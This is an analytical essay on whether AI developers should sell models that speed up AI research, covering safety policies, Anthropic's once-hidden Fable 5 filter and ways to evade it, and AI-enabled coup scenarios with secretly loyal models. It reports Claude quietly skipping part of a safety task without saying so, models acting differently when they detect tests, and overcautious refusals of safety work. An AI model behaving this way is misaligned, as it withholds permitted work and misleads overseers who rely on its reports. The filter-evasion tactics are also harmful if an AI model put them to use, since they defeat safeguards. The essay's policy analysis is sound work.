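Anthropic wrote, "It isn't obvious whether accelerating AI development in general increases or reduces risks", and called the effects hard to quantify. A footnote gives reasons on both sides. Faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet capable enough to be dangerous. It also leaves less time to improve safeguards and for the rest of the world to understand and regulate AI. On the other side, faster progress might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.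 Advanced AI might also arrive while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And it might arrive before chips are extremely plentiful, which would limit how suddenly anyone could scale it up.

The reasons for welcoming acceleration apply mainly to the leading companies, because they determine when advanced AI first arrives. But selling a research-capable model mainly speeds up the companies behind them. Selling does little to make advanced AI arrive while chips are scarce, unless the competition makes the leader hurry, and it preserves a democratic lead only if the seller can keep authoritarian states from buying the model. The worry about weaker safeguards is entirely about the companies behind. So the balance of reasons looks worse for sharing the ability than for acceleration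 in general, which is the subject of Anthropic's footnote.

The argument depends on the recipients having weaker safeguards and needing Anthropic's help. The report gives no evidence for either. Anthropic nonetheless treated acceleration as a caveat to its conclusion that its work passes a cost-benefit test.

### What the safety policies guard against

Frontier developers publish safety policies that name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each and commit the developer to certain measures when a model crosses it. The measures show which danger the developer has in mind. One would expect a developer to limit what customers can do if it feared they would use the model to speed up AI development, and to improve security if it feared theft.

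The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy addresses the risk of biological weapons partly by controlling how customers use the company's models. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, Anthropic promises to screen requests automatically, give trusted users special access, and secure the model weights.

The threshold for AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective increase is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is close to that. But Anthropic's August report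 describes a doubling as a possible early warning, and the company worries most about a runaway process that yields an effective increase of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year.

If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to take on ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical internal AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. None of these measures limits customers' AI research. The policy's more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry call for a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. They also cover employees, including the chief executive. A customer who used the model to train a better one,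 safely and for ordinary commercial reasons, would not obviously be a problem under any of these measures or recommendations.

Anthropic makes one promise that limits release. If it is clearly ahead with a model that crosses the threshold, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Selling research help to rivals would shorten that lead, so it could end the promise sooner.

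Google DeepMind has changed how it classifies the ability to do AI research. Clymer and colleagues quote the company's 2025 description of the risk as the misuse of models that speed up AI progress, leading to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models", which is close to the worry about sharing. In version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, the misuse chapter covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Machine-learning research is in a separate chapter with misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. This suggests that the company now worries at least as much about what the model might do as about what a customer might do with it.

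Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does include measures that could affect access. For any critical ability, it requires a safety case (an argument that severe risks are acceptably low), which a company body must approve before general release. For AI research, it recommends particularly high security. Google DeepMind's announcement of the framework adds that at advanced levels of this ability, large-scale use inside the company can also pose a risk, so the safety case must cover it. But the company makes these judgements itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the update an improvement but criticises its limited external accountability.

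Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards even during development. According to a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the requirements differ among the three main categories. High ability in biology and chemistry or in hacking calls for security controls and, if OpenAI releases the model, safeguards against misuse. High ability in AI self-improvement calls for security controls only. The post notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the Critical level.

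That gap first became a practical problem in hacking. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a new model, whereas the earlier models it had assessed had reached only High. By August the company was rewriting its whole safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

All three companies treat AI research as dangerous mainly because somebody might steal the model, an employee might abuse it, or the model might go wrong. The emphasis on theft makes sense because a thief with the weights gets the feedback loop, while a subscriber gets only extra labour. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's security still isn't meant to stop nation states. None of the three policies has a rule about how much faster customers may become at building AI, which is the danger Anthropic described in section 6.1. When Anthropic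 did limit Fable 5's help with AI development, it went beyond the measures its policy lists for this ability.

Companies can also change their thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to be a model that could "significantly help" people make them, and is now one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may already give significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

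### Why it might be no worse

One objection is that the gains are still modest. In February 2026 Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff, and none thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low at the time, though it didn't think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

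The objection was stronger then than it is now. On CoBench, a test made from research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, the company's unreleased Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of the problems. Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could fully replace its research staff. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 50.3%. Customers are therefore some way behind Anthropic's own researchers, and both are some way from full automation. The remaining work may be the hardest to automate. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists but not research taste, creativity or the planning of a long research agenda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans meant to supervise it*.

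Better AI also does not yet speed up every other field. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic looked for such acceleration in its August report. One robotics expert put it at about 10%, and people in biotechnology saw little effect on development times because laboratory work is slow. This evidence is thin, and Mowshowitz expects that the experts are underestimating what is coming. But it suggests that a general improvement in AI would take a while to produce results such as new weapons.

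The need for chips is the more lasting obstacle. Clymer and colleagues define a danger threshold at which AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with "little compute" and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They count anything less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training as "little compute", so a model could pass the threshold even if only someone with an enormous data centre could use it to reach those abilities.

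Anthropic concentrates on biological and chemical weapons rather than nuclear ones because, it argues, knowledge can greatly speed up the development of biological weapons, while a would-be nuclear power is held back more by a lack of materials. AI research is more like nuclear weapons in this respect, with chips as the scarce material. For a small group that wants to do harm, help with biology is therefore much more dangerous than help with AI research. The reverse is true for a company with a great many chips and poor safeguards, because it wants a better model and has no use for a virus. Few recipients could do serious damage with research help, and most of them are well known, unlike would-be terrorists.

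Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs and companies publish results, and rivals sell similar models, so refusing to sell may only delay a recipient until it finds another supplier. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others already impose. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to assess absolute risk, the total risk if every developer behaved the same way. Absolute risk can be much larger than marginal risk. If five companies each reason that a customer could buy the same help from the other four, all five will sell, and each will be right that its refusal would have made little difference.

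Clymer and colleagues add that spreading AI may strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. But they would still be cautious about sharing models that can rapidly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes until somebody has shown that society can withstand the attacks.

### Does automated research help capabilities more than safety?

If AI sped up safety research as much as it sped up everything else, sharing it would be much less worrying. Lermen argues that it won't, because progress in safety is harder to measure. Capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks, has plenty of clear scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. An automated researcher can try many changes and keep those that raise the score, and it is hard for a model to fake a solution to a problem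 it can't solve. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has few such scores, and nobody has a good test of whether a system is honest when honesty is inconvenient.

Models can also behave differently when they notice a test. Anthropic found internal signs during testing that its Mythos model recognised an evaluation in 29% of cases, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed these internal signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more. This is a bigger problem for honesty tests than for coding tests, because a model can act honestly just for the test, but it has to write working code to pass a coding test.

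Lermen's last reason is that alignment involves unanswered questions, such as what an AI system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. More experiments don't obviously help with these.

AI systems may also be less willing to do safety research than capabilities research, because safety research more often looks like an attempt to do harm. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused safety research tasks for dubious reasons, though Anthropic called such refusals rare in ordinary use and easy to work around. The August report describes a more troubling case. Anthropic wanted to study training data that makes a model misbehave, and asked Claude to find new kinds. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and didn't make this clear. Staff found out three days later by reading its notebook. Mowshowitz has some sympathy for Claude,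 since the task could also help someone who wanted to make a model misbehave, and thinks Claude needs to feel free to refuse openly.

The main counterevidence is Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents far outdid two human researchers on an AI safety problem. But the result also fits Lermen's argument, because the problem had a numerical score. A better test would be work that can only be judged by thinking it through. According to the newsletter theinnermostloop (2026), in *Welcome to August 15, 2026*, Redwood Research and Anthropic launched a Conceptual Reasoning Index in August to measure this kind of reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6, and scores have been rising linearly. This is a reason to doubt that conceptual work will stay beyond AI systems, though scoring well on arguments is still some way from solving an alignment problem.

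Lermen's contrast is also slightly overstated. Capabilities researchers have to decide which ideas deserve a large training run, and benchmarks don't make that decision for them. Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks may not lead to real productivity. The asymmetry is probably real, but it is one of degree, and nobody has a good estimate of its size.

Even if AI sped up safety research only moderately less than capabilities research, the difference would matter. Suppose a dangerous ability is a year away, and AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast. The ability then arrives in six months, when safety researchers have done nine months of work at the old pace instead of twelve. If both speeds had doubled, they would have done the full twelve. Legislators and vaccine factories, which AI speeds up much less, would have had half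 the time in either case.

Withholding the model doesn't restore the original twelve months, however, because the developer still uses it internally. Withholding it does slow down outsiders, including safety researchers at universities and nonprofits as well as rival companies. Some safety research, such as working out what an AI should do when its instructions conflict, needs few chips and could benefit a great deal from cheap extra labour. Unfortunately, there is also the least evidence so far that AI can do this kind of research.

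## Can a developer sell a model while withholding its help with AI research?

Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model on public sale. Customers could use it for coding, finance or science, but Anthropic didn't want rivals to use it to build frontier models. Its first restriction caused so much anger that the company replaced it within two days. The replacement is more honest with users, but by Anthropic's own account it blocks more harmless work.

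### Contract terms and closed accounts

Before Anthropic had a filter to withhold help with AI research, it relied on contracts. According to mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude, and its usage policy bans distillation. A contract term costs almost nothing and never blocks a harmless request by mistake, but it restrains only customers who keep their word. Anthropic makes this argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, and says a filter avoids speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

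The ban is also awkward to apply to a whole company, because under the terms a rival developer's engineers may use Claude to fix the payroll system but not to fix the training code for a competing model.

When Anthropic learns of a breach, it can close the account, as it did to OpenAI in August 2025. Closing an account stops the customer's payroll work along with its training work, and it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5 that month. It also works poorly against customers that hide who they are. Anthropic said after the Fable 5 launch that its main targets were foreign adversaries, and Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that contract terms and account bans are almost useless against them.

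### The filter that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The launch post described the model's other filters but not the one for AI development, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

Anthropic has since rewritten that page, but Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, copied the original. Anthropic said there that it was limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). It gave three examples: pretraining pipelines (software that prepares text and feeds it into the main training run), distributed training infrastructure (which divides a training run among thousands of chips), and the design of AI chips. Few organisations do any of this on a large scale, and someone adapting a small model for a hospital needs almost none of it.

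This filter left Fable 5 to answer the request itself, but less well, and nothing on the screen would show this. The other filters openly switch the user to Claude Opus 4.8. The original passage named some ways to weaken the answers. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal activity as it runs to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a company can switch on for some requests and off for others.

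Anthropic's early prototypes for weakening a model while it runs caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company called apparent distress in the model. Anthropic's measures of distress didn't rise with the version it launched.

Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures don't measure how often the filter would be right. Outsiders couldn't check either number, since customers had no way to tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

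The main reason Anthropic gave was the worry, described in section 6.1 of its February risk report, that it might speed up developers with weaker safeguards. The original passage added that recent models could speed up their own development. According to the system card, the filter also reduces a different risk. If another frontier developer let Claude do important research, and Claude turned out to have goals of its own, Claude might undermine that research where Anthropic couldn't easily see it. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but a model that is less useful for frontier research gives rivals less reason to take that risk.

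### The reversal

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Claude claiming to have become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. Goldman (2026) notes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

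Late on Wednesday Anthropic announced that it would make the filter visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to the most recent Opus model, and the user sees a notice. For programmers who connect their own software to Claude, a flagged request fails by default and they receive a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

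Anthropic's explanation, which Mowshowitz reprints, describes a real tradeoff between letting users see when a filter acts and keeping the filter narrow. If users can see when it acts, they can reword a flagged request until it gets through. To withstand this, the filter must also flag many harmless requests that resemble the ones it is meant to stop. Users can't probe a hidden filter this way, so it can be narrow. Anthropic chose to hide the filter because that let it launch quickly while flagging very few harmless requests. When it reversed the decision, it warned users to expect more harmless requests to be flagged while it improved the classifiers.

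Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but still thinks the hidden filter was a serious mistake. Suppose it acts on only 0.03% of requests, but 3% of requests come from people who fear that Claude is secretly holding back. He thinks that would be much worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of requests, ten times as many. The figures are hypothetical, but he seems right. An open downgrade harms only the people whose requests it affects, and they still get Opus, whereas a secret one gives users reason to suspect every odd answer about machine learning, including the many that the filter never touched.

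The revised passage in the system card, dated June 11, says that the filter narrowly targets frontier development and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research, but it gives no new estimate of the share of traffic affected. Users had little time to check this. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and the models didn't return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

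### How much the fallback withholds

A rival whose request falls back to another model still gets help from a strong one. Several comparisons in the system card show roughly how much help the rival loses.

| Test | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 69.6 times | 32.6 times |
| Hard software tasks (FrontierCode, Diamond set) | 29.3% | 13.4% |
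| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80% | 69.2% |

The training test is the closest to AI research. Anthropic gives the model a program that trains a small language model and measures how many times faster the model can make it run. The 69.6-fold speedup is from the less restricted Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 managed less than half of that, partly because it usually stopped after one round of improvements. Its best attempts came close to those of the older Opus 4.7, which averaged 50.7. A rival's engineers could tell Opus 4.8 to keep going, so the fallback probably hinders them less than the table suggests.

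The fallback also gets better over time, because flagged requests go to the latest Opus, which by August was Opus 5. With the startup Intology's software around it, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on PostTrainBench. A capable rival can therefore make up much of what the filter withholds, either with good engineering or by waiting for the next Opus. The filter mostly delays rivals' access to this help, and may do so by only a few months.

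Anthropic could withhold more by refusing flagged requests outright or sending them to a much weaker model. But each false positive would then do more harm, and the company already expects many of them.

### Why AI research is hard to filter

Anthropic has described its hacking filter in more detail than its filter for AI development. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity and takes little compute, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the second model on prohibited conversations about hacking and on attacks by automated testers. With the filter on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's hacking tests, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the filter.

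A filter for AI development has less evidence to work with, because most of a rival's requests look like those of other users. Very large training runs do need some special engineering, such as keeping a run going when a few of its thousands of chips fail, which may be why Anthropic listed distributed training among its targets.

Requests for help with frontier development are also rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter flags will be innocent. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 100 (0.01%) are from rivals doing frontier development. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 requests from rivals and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one in twelve flagged requests will come from a rival doing frontier development.

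This share depends heavily on how common real frontier development is, which the developer doesn't know. With the same filter:

| Real frontier requests per million | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flagged requests that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | about 1 in 2 |

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% implies a more precise filter than this one, since it would flag only 300 requests in a million. If 90 of those were real, the other 210, or 70%, would still be wrongly flagged. For half its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 11,000.

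The mistakes would also be spread unevenly, because a filter for AI development will rarely misfire on a request for a poem. If all 1,000 mistakes in the example fell on 10,000 requests from university and open-source AI researchers, one in ten of those requests would go to the weaker model, while almost nobody else would notice the filter.

False positives are a bigger problem for agents, because an agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one job. At an error rate of 0.1% per request, a job with 300 requests has a 26% chance of at least one wrong flag. Something similar happened when Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of realistic coding tasks. In 20.9% of attempts, a filter was triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the job. Anthropic doesn't say which filter was responsible, though the one for hacking seems most likely. Fable 5 still scored 84.3%, compared with 88%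 for Mythos 5.

Real rivals can also avoid the filter by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. Building a pretraining pipeline involves removing duplicate web pages, converting files, sharing work evenly among many computers and restarting jobs after a crash. A bank or a film studio might ask for help with any of these. Somebody has to plan the pipeline and fit the pieces together, but the rival's engineers can do that, or they can use an open-weight model with no filter. However, Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models is largest on long, complex jobs, so a rival that gives it only fragments loses some of that advantage. Even a filter that rivals can evade might therefore reduce Fable 5 from a researcher to a coding assistant for them, which would help if the aim is to slow them down.

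Rewording a request takes less effort than splitting it. Mowshowitz quotes a user who reported, probably as a joke, that Fable 5 would help with research on the inner workings of AI models as long as he kept mentioning safety and never wrote "improve". If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, a rival would have a better than even chance after seven tries. But a developer that looks at each customer's requests together can easily notice one who rewords the same flagged request seven times. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that extend over many requests. A rival can respond by using many accounts, and honest businesses have to accept that Anthropic stores their data.

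The biology filter gives some idea of how such filters change after launch. At first it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter the day after launch but got a normal answer a day later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the filter's blocks by about 85% in August. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

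So a developer can fairly quickly stop a broad filter from annoying the general public, but people whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden work wait much longer. Anthropic has promised a trusted access programme for vetted biology researchers and has one for security experts. The Fable 5 launch post offered no such programme to AI researchers.

### Whether the restriction survives, and whether others have one

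It is unclear whether newer Claude models have the restriction. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and the summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model give biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas with extra safeguards but don't mention AI development. The section on new safeguards, where the June card described the restriction, is gone. However, the restriction's absence from a summary is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped it, because the summary and introduction don't announce its end, and Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 also left it out on the day it took effect. The same doubt applies to Fable 5.2, released in November.

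OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no such restriction in their safety policies. Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the reversal.

This doesn't prove that other companies' models help rivals as fully as they help everyone else. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company makes its models hold back on some subjects in ways that users can't see. If a company secretly weakened its model for competitors, outsiders would find it very hard to detect. Anthropic attracted this much anger partly because it had written the practice down. Ideally, other developers concluded that they should tell users when they limit a model, but they could also have concluded that they should leave such limits out of the system card.

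### A safety measure or a commercial one?

Making the filter visible addressed the objection to secrecy, at least for the future. Secrecy would have been particularly damaging to science, because a university group measuring how well Fable 5 can train other models might have unknowingly published the score of a weakened version. It was also in tension with Anthropic's own worry that Claude might undermine research at another company, as Mowshowitz notes. A developer that got strangely poor answers could not have told whether the cause was a filter or a misbehaving model. Interconnects had called a model that gets less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned". After the change, it praised Anthropic for acting quickly but said that this did not fully repair the broken trust.

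Making the refusals visible does not address the objection that the filter harms academic and open research. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic replies that the filter is narrow and estimates that it affects fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But for a seller with, say, 300,000 business customers, 0.1% is 300 organisations, enough to include every frontier developer and many university laboratories.

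Blocking a university also does little to slow AI development. In the earlier worked example, giving a university laboratory access raised the combined research speed by only about 2%. Blocking such a laboratory by mistake loses some useful research, possibly including safety research. A filter that judged the customer as well as the request could let these laboratories through, but Anthropic would then need to know who its customers are, and the ones it most wants to block would lie about that.

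The most damaging accusation was that Anthropic had presented a commercial restriction as a safety measure. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Interconnects asked why AI research alone had no visible filter, and took this as a sign that the company was protecting its market position. Anthropic's switch to a visible filter answers that particular point. Mkotlikov also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for training its models on the open internet and then objecting when others learn from its models' answers.

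Mowshowitz replies that any company may reasonably refuse to let competitors use its product to build competing ones, whether its motive is safety, profit or both. He says Ball himself later gave Anthropic credit for the quick correction and called its other filters crude but basically necessary. This is a fair defence of the restriction, but it doesn't settle Anthropic's claim that the restriction reduces risk.

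The filter's design gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's stated motive. Anthropic says it worries about developers with weaker safeguards, but the filter doesn't take safeguards into account, so it treats a frontier company that tests its models thoroughly the same as one that does no testing. A company that cared only about its lead would have built much the same filter. The design isn't proof of bad faith, though, because checking each rival's safeguards would be difficult and commercially awkward.

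Mowshowitz finds another tension in the system card. Anthropic concludes there that Mythos 5 isn't close to replacing its researchers and doesn't cross its threshold for dangerous AI research ability, yet it considers the model's help with AI research dangerous enough to keep from rivals. Both could be true, because the threshold is very high and a model well short of it could still help a rival a lot, though it would then help Anthropic a lot too.

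Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected most strongly to this. The company with the best model was keeping it for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. His counter-proposal was that the leader should give up using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. (He doesn't want to slow AI down himself. He was arguing that people who do want to should start with their own company.)

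In its system card, Anthropic expresses concern about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development", and by that standard Howard has a point. In the earlier worked example, the leader accounts for 88% of the two companies' combined research speed before the rival gets any access, and a filter on customers doesn't reduce the leader's speed. Anthropic can monitor its own researchers closely and apply its safeguards to whatever they build, which it can't do for a rival. That is a reason to prefer Anthropic's acceleration to a careless company's, but it doesn't make Anthropic any slower.

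## How dangerous is it if one developer keeps the ability to itself?

Howard's objection to Anthropic's filter was that the company with the best model would race ahead while hindering everyone else. How much this should worry other people depends on how far ahead one company could get and what it could do to them with that lead. Nobody has observed either, but there is now some evidence about what frontier developers keep to themselves.

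### How a small lead grows

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research, and it doesn't release the model. The software feedback loop then runs only inside that company, and each round gives its researchers better help than the last. Meanwhile, the rival works at the old pace on a model comparable to one the leader has already replaced.

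In most industries, companies that are behind catch up partly by studying the leader's product. Carmakers take apart rivals' cars, and AI developers distil rivals' models. They can't do this with a model that its developer uses only internally.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leader starts 4 months ahead and its research goes ten times faster than usual for three months, while the rival doesn't speed up. The leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes three, so the lead grows to 4 + 30 − 3 = 31 months. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, 31 months before December 2026, so the rival would be roughly as far behind the leader as GPT-4o is behind today's best models.

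Nobody has measured a speed-up close to tenfold. METR estimated Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the old one. At that pace, a four-month lead would grow to just under seven months after three months, and to about fifteen after a year. Even these gains assume that the rival has no speed-up of its own, which is hard to believe given OpenAI's figures on its agents.

A tenfold pace would also require much faster software progress, because new chips wouldn't arrive any sooner. If chips and software normally each contribute half of the progress, software would have to improve 19 times as fast for overall progress to be ten times as fast.

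Still, developers do consider such speeds. Anthropic treats a ninefold yearly increase as normal. At ten times the pace, ten years of that growth would fit into one year, an increase of about 3.5 billion times. This is within the range of runaway growth that the company says it worries about most.

### How long the monopoly lasts

The 31-month figure holds only if the rival stands still, the leader keeps up its speed, and nobody steals anything. The table changes these assumptions one at a time. Figures are in months of ordinary progress, and the lead starts at four months.

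| What happens during the three months | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival keeps its old pace | 30 | 3 | 31 |
| The rival triples its speed with weaker tools | 30 | 9 | 25 |
| The rival gets an equally good model after one month | 30 | 21 | 13 |
| The rival has an equally good model throughout | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| The leader's ideas get harder to find | 12.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
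| The rival steals the model after two months and then works at half the leader's speed | 30 | 29 (mostly copied) | 5 |

For each month that the rival goes without an equally good model, it falls another nine months of ordinary progress behind. The length of the monopoly therefore matters much more than the size of the original lead.

The original lead still matters because it sets how long the monopoly is likely to last. A rival that is four months behind and keeps working at the old pace reaches the leader's starting point after four months. It can then speed up too, and from then on it stays four months behind the leader. But those four months now contain 40 months' worth of ordinary progress, and what one company can do to another depends on the gap in ability on a given day.

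The leader's steady tenfold pace also assumes that its AI workforce improves just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which happens when r is exactly 1. If r is higher, the leader speeds up every month and the figure of 31 is too low. The row with harder ideas shows a weaker case, in which the leader gets a single jump in research effort, as a company renting a model would, and each doubling of its software halves the growth it gets from the same effort. It starts at ten times the old pace but slows quickly, and its software gains about a year of ordinary progress over the three months.

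Theft would nearly close the gap, but the thief would have the model's abilities without the developer's safeguards, and the public would gain nothing. In three of the interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, researchers doubted that a company could keep such an advantage secret, because employees change jobs, spies succeed and other companies make the same discoveries independently. These are reasons to expect a monopoly to end eventually, but in the illustration a few months of monopoly are enough to do most of the damage.

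### How a lead could become power over others

A company that is 31 months ahead would at least be extremely rich. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that such a company could also gain a more dangerous kind of power. The report, from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

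Forethought is describing AI far more capable than today's, better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. The ability to do AI research matters because it could produce all of these abilities at about the same time. It could also give them to one company first, since a leader whose AI surpasses human researchers would improve its software much faster than its rivals.

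Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or warn somebody. A leader with enough capable AI would depend on far fewer people. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, each working five times as many hours as a person. This relies on the large assumption that the AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. But even with a thousandth as many copies, the AI workforce would be larger than that of any company today.

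A chief executive or government official could limit the newest systems to a few trusted people, for what may well be genuine reasons of security or productivity. Those people could then have AI develop weapons without any engineers who might raise the alarm. They could hack into autonomous weapons the armed forces already have, or plan a more traditional takeover, with AI producing the propaganda and looking for weak points in the constitution. They wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

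A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could also order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to one person. That generation would pass the loyalty on to the models it designed, perhaps including some that an army later bought. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Inspectors would struggle to detect a hidden loyalty, especially if the company was far ahead of them technically.

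Some steps in this chain are weak. New weapons need factories, materials and tests, which software does little to speed up, and the experts Anthropic consulted for its August report had so far seen little effect of AI on robotics or biotechnology. Hacking avoids the need for factories, but only works if armies have already handed control of important weapons to AI. The political route requires neither factories nor AI-controlled weapons, but it is the hardest to assess because nobody knows how much a superhuman strategist could achieve against courts, voters and a hostile press.

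A government might also step in long before a coup. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that if a company kept such a model to itself, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them", and the possibility of government intervention came up in seven of the 25 interviews. The US Commerce Department showed in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models from customers within days of their release. But a government that took over a company's models would have exclusive access itself. Forethought considers heads of state and military officials among the most likely people to plot a coup, and advises governments not to centralise AI development in one project unless they must do so to reduce other risks.

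Forethought thinks the risk is much higher when a single company leads, but still serious when several companies have similar models, because an executive at any of them, or a senior official, could misuse their position. It recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent stakeholders, which could include legislators and auditors as well as competitors.

Anthropic accepts part of the argument. In its August report, which Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that very rapid progress could change power structures "both within and between nations". Its example, as in the February report, is an authoritarian regime. Forethought, by contrast, thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI. The reasoning about a growing lead doesn't depend on the leader being a foreign government, though it's natural for a company to picture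 the danger as coming from abroad.

### What researchers expect companies to do

All of this assumes that a developer would keep its best research model to itself. The best evidence on what people working in AI expect is a set of 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers found some of them through papers and conference workshops, but the largest group, ten, came through recommendations and personal contacts. The interviewers asked whether organisations would release AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research or keep them internal, and for what purpose.

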